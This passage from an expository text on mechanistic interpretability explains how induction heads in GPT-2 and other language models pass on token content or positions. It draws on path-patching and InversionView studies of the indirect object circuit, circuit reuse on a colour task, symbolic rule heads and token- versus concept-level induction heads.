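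This objection is weaker against request patching, because the predicted answer comes from the target's own context. A broad transfer of the donor's state would probably favour the donor's answer or raise several answers together. It wouldn't readily explain why the model names the city in a story that the donor never contained. The objection is stronger against Liu's patch, because the correct answer is the same number in the donor and the target. Any state that carries that number, or merely makes the shuffled text easier to process, could raise the score.

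Quirke's control suggests a stricter unrelated-donor check for induction heads. In the shuffled patch, slot 4 would receive X from the prompt BOS Q X C D E Q, which keeps the token the same but changes its tag to "after Q". If the logit of X rises as much as it does with the tag "after A", the patch has made X more likely without relying on the match.

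## Circuits in which an induction head passes on a position

An induction head's output normally raises the logit of the token the head attended to, but in some circuits later heads seem to rely on that output for the position of the match. In that case, the induction head uses content to find the token it attends to but passes on that token's position, so the kind of information a head passes on is poor evidence of how it chose where to attend.

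### Finding the indirect object

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is Mary, the indirect object. The logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the repeated name, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

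Using path patching, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 heads, which work in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", several heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and copy information from there.
3. Also at the final "to", name mover heads attend to one of the names and copy it. The output of the S-Inhibition heads changes their queries so that they attend less to John and more to Mary.

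Induction heads take part in the first step. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". Copying "went" doesn't help the model, because the answer is a name, but the induction heads still matter. With only the 26 heads working normally, the logit difference was about 3.10. Removing the four induction heads among them lowered it to 0.97, while keeping head 5.5 and removing the other three lowered it to 2.12.

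### The name or its place

The S-Inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the name John, wherever it appears, or away from the position where John first appeared. Wang and colleagues call the first a token signal and the second a position signal. To separate them, they replaced the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from donor sentences in which the repeated name, its position, or both were different.

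The table shows the patches for a target that mentions Mary, then John, then John again. The donor names are examples, but the results are averages over many sentences. A positive number means the model ranks Mary above John, and a negative number means the reverse.

| Names in the donor | Repeated name | Its first place | Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John | John | Second | 3.55 |
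| Anna, Paul, Paul | Unrelated | Second | 2.45 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Mary | Second | 1.77 |
| John, Mary, John | John | First | −0.99 |
| Paul, Anna, Paul | Unrelated | First | −1.96 |
| Mary, John, Mary | Mary | First | −3.16 |

The fourth row is the most informative. The donor repeats John, as the target does, so a token signal alone would still steer the model towards Mary. But John comes first in the donor, while Mary comes first in the target. The model switches to John, as expected if the name movers avoid a position.

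Changing only the place lowers the logit difference by 4.54, and changing only the name from John to Mary lowers it by 1.78. Wang and colleagues summarise the six results as

$$\mathrm{LD} \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other, while $s_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the opposite name. All six measured values are higher than this formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the average error to about 0.10. The constant probably reflects the rest of the model, which still processes the original sentence and slightly favours Mary.

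### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "John" rather than the first, so an earlier head has to put information about the first "John" at the second. Wang and colleagues found two kinds of head that do this. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads attend from the second "John" to the word after the first.

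They patched the outputs of both kinds together. Donors that changed the position of the repeated name caused at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads directly. Donors with different names in the same positions caused less than 8 per cent of that drop.

The second result rules out the simplest token-copying account, in which these heads send the repeated name to the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the name at the S-Inhibition heads does have an effect, so they probably read the name directly from the second "John".

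The results don't support fixed-slot routing, even though the signal is about position. If a head always read the same slot, swapping the two names would usually leave the word there unchanged. Its input would change only if the slot held a name or the state there carried one, and changing the names had little effect. The large effect of changing position fits heads that follow the repeated name.

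The inputs to the induction heads also suggest that they match content. Wang and colleagues found that the induction heads' keys are affected by heads 2.2 and 4.11, two of GPT-2's main previous-token heads. A positional pointer of the kind Olsson and colleagues reported would require earlier heads to affect the queries too, but Wang and colleagues looked for such heads and found no significant effect. In this task, the induction heads appear to pass on a position without using one to find the token they attend to.

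A behavioural test fits this account of the circuit. When Mary also appeared twice before the final clause, making both names duplicates, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time. The error rate was only 0.4 per cent when the extra mention was of John instead, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

### What kind of position it is

The signal could be an absolute index, the distance between the two occurrences of John, or the order of the names. Wang and colleagues tested for an absolute index using donors with longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal doesn't depend on an exact index. They expected the signal to be mostly the distance, partly because of the evidence for pointer arithmetic in GPT-2.

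In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) examined the same heads with a different method. They trained a second model, the decoder, to generate sentences that would produce a given activation. They then ran those sentences through GPT-2 and kept the ones whose activations were close to the original. The activation probably encodes what these sentences have in common, and details that vary among them are probably encoded weakly or not at all.

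| Heads | What the matching sentences share |
|---|---|
| Induction 5.5 and 6.9 | Place of the name's earlier occurrence |
| Induction 5.8 | The same, most of the time |
| Induction 5.9 | Almost nothing |
| Duplicate-token 3.0 | Place of the repeated name |
| Duplicate-token 0.1 and 0.10 | The name |
| S-Inhibition 7.3 and 8.6 | Place of the repeated name relative to the other name |
| S-Inhibition 7.9 | The name and its place |
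| S-Inhibition 8.10 | The name and, most of the time, its place |

For head 7.3, the matching sentences had different names at different absolute positions, but the repeated name always came before the other one. Together, the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads contain both kinds of information, as they must, given the patching results. Wang and colleagues had assumed that duplicate-token heads copy a position, but two of the three seem to copy the name instead.

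The sentences printed for induction head 5.5 are also evidence against distance being the main signal. The original activation came from a sentence in which the name recurs after 8 tokens. Two of the matching sentences have gaps of 13 and 14 tokens, yet their activations are within 0.03 of the original on a scale where 0 means the same direction. The activation from a sentence with a gap of 11 tokens is much further away, at 0.37. The matching sentences all repeat the first of the two names, while the sentence at 0.37 repeats the second.

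This is only one set of examples, and the output could still encode distance weakly. But order explains these examples better than distance does, and also explains why longer openings had no effect.

### A position or the word "and"

The induction heads might send this signal just by copying the next token, as they normally do. In every sentence template that Wang and colleagues used, the first name comes directly before "and", while the second comes before another word, such as "went". If an induction head copies "and", its output shows that the repeated name was the first one. The S-Inhibition heads could use this as a position signal even though the induction head copied only an ordinary word.

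This explanation fits all the results for the induction heads:

| Change in the donor | Word after the first occurrence | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Different names, same places | Unchanged | Under 8% of the reference drop |
| Repeated name in the other place | Changes between "and" and another word | At least 88% |
| Longer opening | Unchanged | None |

The first two effects come from patching the induction and duplicate-token heads together, and the third from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues also found that heads 5.5 and 6.9 raise the logit of the next token on repeated random sequences, so both do copy in the usual way. They did not investigate how the heads produce the position signal.

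Huang and colleagues can't separate the two explanations either, because they trained their decoder on the same kind of sentence. In these sentences, "and" always follows the repeated name when that name comes first, so the decoder had no examples in which the order stayed the same but the next word changed.

The duplicate-token heads have a similar problem. They attend to the name itself, but the second name always follows "and", so by layer 3 a previous-token head could have tagged that name with "after and". Head 3.0 could then copy the tag.

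A sentence such as "Mary went inside and John went upstairs, then John gave a drink to" would help to show whether the induction heads pass on a position or only the next word. The word "went" follows the first mention of each name, so a head that copied only the next word would send the same signal whichever name was repeated. If changing the position of the repeated name still had a large effect through the induction heads, they would have to be passing on something other than the next word. In GPT-2 that could be a position, since absolute position embeddings enter the values as well as the keys.

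### The same heads find a colour

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether this circuit also works on a different task. Each prompt gives a solved example, then lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 Small performed poorly on the task.

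Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2 per cent of heads for each task. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78 per cent) appeared in both. Such a large overlap isn't automatic. They also examined a task in which the model has to complete a year with a later one, and only 3 of the 18 components in that circuit also took part in the indirect object task.

In the coloured-objects task, duplicate-token and induction heads attend from the object in the question to its earlier mention or to the token after it. These heads must use content, because changing the object in the question changes where they should attend. Heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers then move information from the question to the end of the prompt, where the mover heads use it to select a colour.

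The model always chose one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Blocking three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at about 50 per cent.

GPT-2 Medium has its own inhibition heads, which help with indirect objects but send no useful signal about colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads to split their attention between the two wrong colours, and did the same to a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, compared with 81.5 per cent when they redirected only the inhibition heads. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect object circuit.

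This intervention requires the experimenters to know the right answer. It shows that the later part of the circuit can use an inhibition signal in a new task, but not what that signal contains. A head that attends to "black" could pass on the colour or its position, and Merullo and colleagues did not distinguish between the two.

The state at "blue" can't contain "pencil", which comes later, so a mover head can't select "blue" by comparing "pencil" with the key at that position. Another head has to either copy "blue" from the state at "pencil", where a previous-token head may have stored it, or pass on the pencil's position.

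A comma follows both the pencil and the necklace, so copying the next token wouldn't distinguish them. If an induction head helps the model choose between the two objects, it must copy some information besides the next token's identity. Donor prompts that list the same coloured objects in a different order would show whether that information is a colour or a position.

### Keeping track of positions in a circuit

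The 78 per cent overlap counts heads regardless of the positions where they act. Comparing lists of heads can show that two tasks use the same components, but not that those components pass on the same information in both tasks.

The circuit for indirect objects is more specific. It includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 per cent, but Wang and colleagues count each head only at the token positions where it contributes. For example, they count head 5.5 at the second "John" but not at "store". Counted this way, the circuit makes up 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position.

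Automated methods for finding circuits often score a component once for the whole prompt, combining its effects at every position, which can hide an important head. Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 1.0 through what it writes at the second "John" and lowers it by 0.9 through what it writes at the final "to". Its combined score is 0.1, so a method that discards small scores would miss it. Scoring the two positions separately would show both effects.

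Combined scores can also hide how a head selects its source. A head that follows a match and one that reads a fixed slot could both have a large effect on the same prompts and look identical in a circuit of whole heads. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to include in the circuit which position each head reads from, and check whether that position changes when the match moves.

Token numbers alone don't work as labels for positions when sentences differ in structure, because the fifth token may be a name in one template and a verb in another. For this reason, Wang and colleagues average activations only within a template and describe positions by role, such as "the token after the first occurrence of the subject". The spacing of roles also needs to vary, as in the shuffled-site control, because otherwise a role could correspond to a fixed token position.

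### A rule that transfers between different tokens

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* examines heads that seem to pass on an abstract rule. The model receives three-token examples and has to complete another. The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. The tokens are arbitrary, so their meanings don't help the model predict the third one.

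The study divides the circuit into three stages, following earlier work. Symbolic abstraction heads represent the tokens in each example by their roles. Symbolic induction heads then continue the pattern of roles, and retrieval heads turn the resulting role back into a token. The symbolic induction heads are named for their effect on the rule, and the study doesn't test whether they also perform ordinary induction.

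To find out what these heads pass on, the study patched their outputs from donor prompts with ten examples into target prompts with one example or none. Matched donors used the same tokens as the target, while other donors followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model, number of examples and rule | No patch | Matched tokens | Different tokens | Random heads |
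|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, one, ABA | 59.5 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, none, ABA | 2.5 | 35.5 | 38.5 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B, one, ABA | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2-2B, none, ABA | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B, one, ABA | 27.0 | 82.5 | 56.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B, none, ABB | 2.5 | 51.5 | 26.5 | 3.5 |

In Llama, donors with different tokens worked as well as matched ones. The test without examples is stronger, because with one example Llama was already right 59.5 per cent of the time and patching random heads also raised its score. With one example, donors with different tokens produced 69 per cent of the matched donors' improvement in Gemma and 52 per cent in Qwen.

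If these heads copied only the donor's answer token, donors with different tokens would have supplied the wrong answer. The heads must therefore pass on something that applies to other tokens, such as "repeat the first item". In Gemma and Qwen, they probably also carry some information about the tokens, which would explain the advantage of matched donors.

The study found further evidence for a general signal by averaging head outputs over many prompts, which removes most information about particular tokens. Adding the resulting vector to Gemma's state raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent on ABA prompts without examples. Disabling the retrieval heads reduced this to 13 per cent, so the model still needed them to turn the signal into a token. However, the study had to multiply the vector by 25 to reach 86 per cent, and accuracy was only 2 per cent with the vector at its normal size.

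"Repeat the first item" could be a rule about roles or about position. Every prompt ends with the first item, a separator, the second item and another separator. The patch takes place at the final separator, where the first item is always three tokens back and the second is one token back. The patched heads might therefore pass on "copy from three tokens back".

An absolute index can't explain the transfer, since a prompt with ten examples ends 54 tokens later than a prompt with one. A relative distance still could, because the distances are the same in both prompts and don't change when the tokens do. Adding extra separators to some of the target prompts would distinguish a role from a distance. A retrieval head that attends to the first item by its role should still find it, while one that attends three tokens back would miss it.

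### Copying a token or a whole word

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of induction heads. Token-level heads copy the next token, as in the standard account. Concept-level heads seem to copy a whole word or name that spans several tokens.

Suppose a model has seen "windowpane" as the three tokens "window", "p" and "ane", and the text before it then appears again. A token-level head attends to "window" and helps predict it. A concept-level head attends to "ane", because earlier layers can combine all three tokens into one word only at that token.

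Feucht and colleagues looked for the two kinds of head by patching head outputs from a prompt with a repeated sequence into one without the repeat. A token-level head should raise the probability of the next token, even when the tokens are random. A head that carries a whole word should also raise the probability of the word's second token, one step before the model has to predict it. The strongest effects on the second token were at least three times as large for real words and names as for random tokens, so these heads don't just copy several tokens at once.

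In Llama-2-7b, the heads with the largest effects on random tokens tended to attend to the next token (correlation 0.63), while those with the largest effects on whole words tended to attend to the word's last token (correlation 0.44). The two sets overlapped little, but some heads did both. For example, head 11.2 was the third-strongest token-level head and also attended to "ane".

Words of different lengths are a problem for a simple positional pointer. The pointer described earlier finds the previous match and moves forward one token, which would lead to "window". Reaching "ane" requires moving forward three tokens, and other words in the test had two to five tokens. A concept-level head therefore needs information about where a word ends, which the tag for the preceding token doesn't provide.

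The attention test has the same weakness as the standard test on repeated random sequences, because the target is always at the same distance. Each prompt contains $n$ random tokens, a word, a line break and the same $n$ tokens again. The word's last token is $n + 1$ tokens before the end, however long the word is.

A second test is less vulnerable to this problem. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words in another language, followed by the start of a list of their English translations. Words and their translations often have different numbers of tokens, so the distance to the right word varies. In other versions of the task, the models had to produce synonyms, antonyms or exact copies.

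Ablating the strongest concept-level heads in Llama-2-7b reduced accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Ablating token-level heads destroyed the model's ability to copy random tokens but not its ability to translate. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, which suggests that both kinds of head can copy them. The separation was weaker for single-token words, and the results of ablating token-level heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

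When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token-level heads and asked a model to copy a sentence, it often produced a paraphrase. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a single line that does the same thing. The remaining heads seem to have preserved the meaning without the exact tokens. Similarly, the translation head that Olsson and colleagues found attends to corresponding words in different languages.
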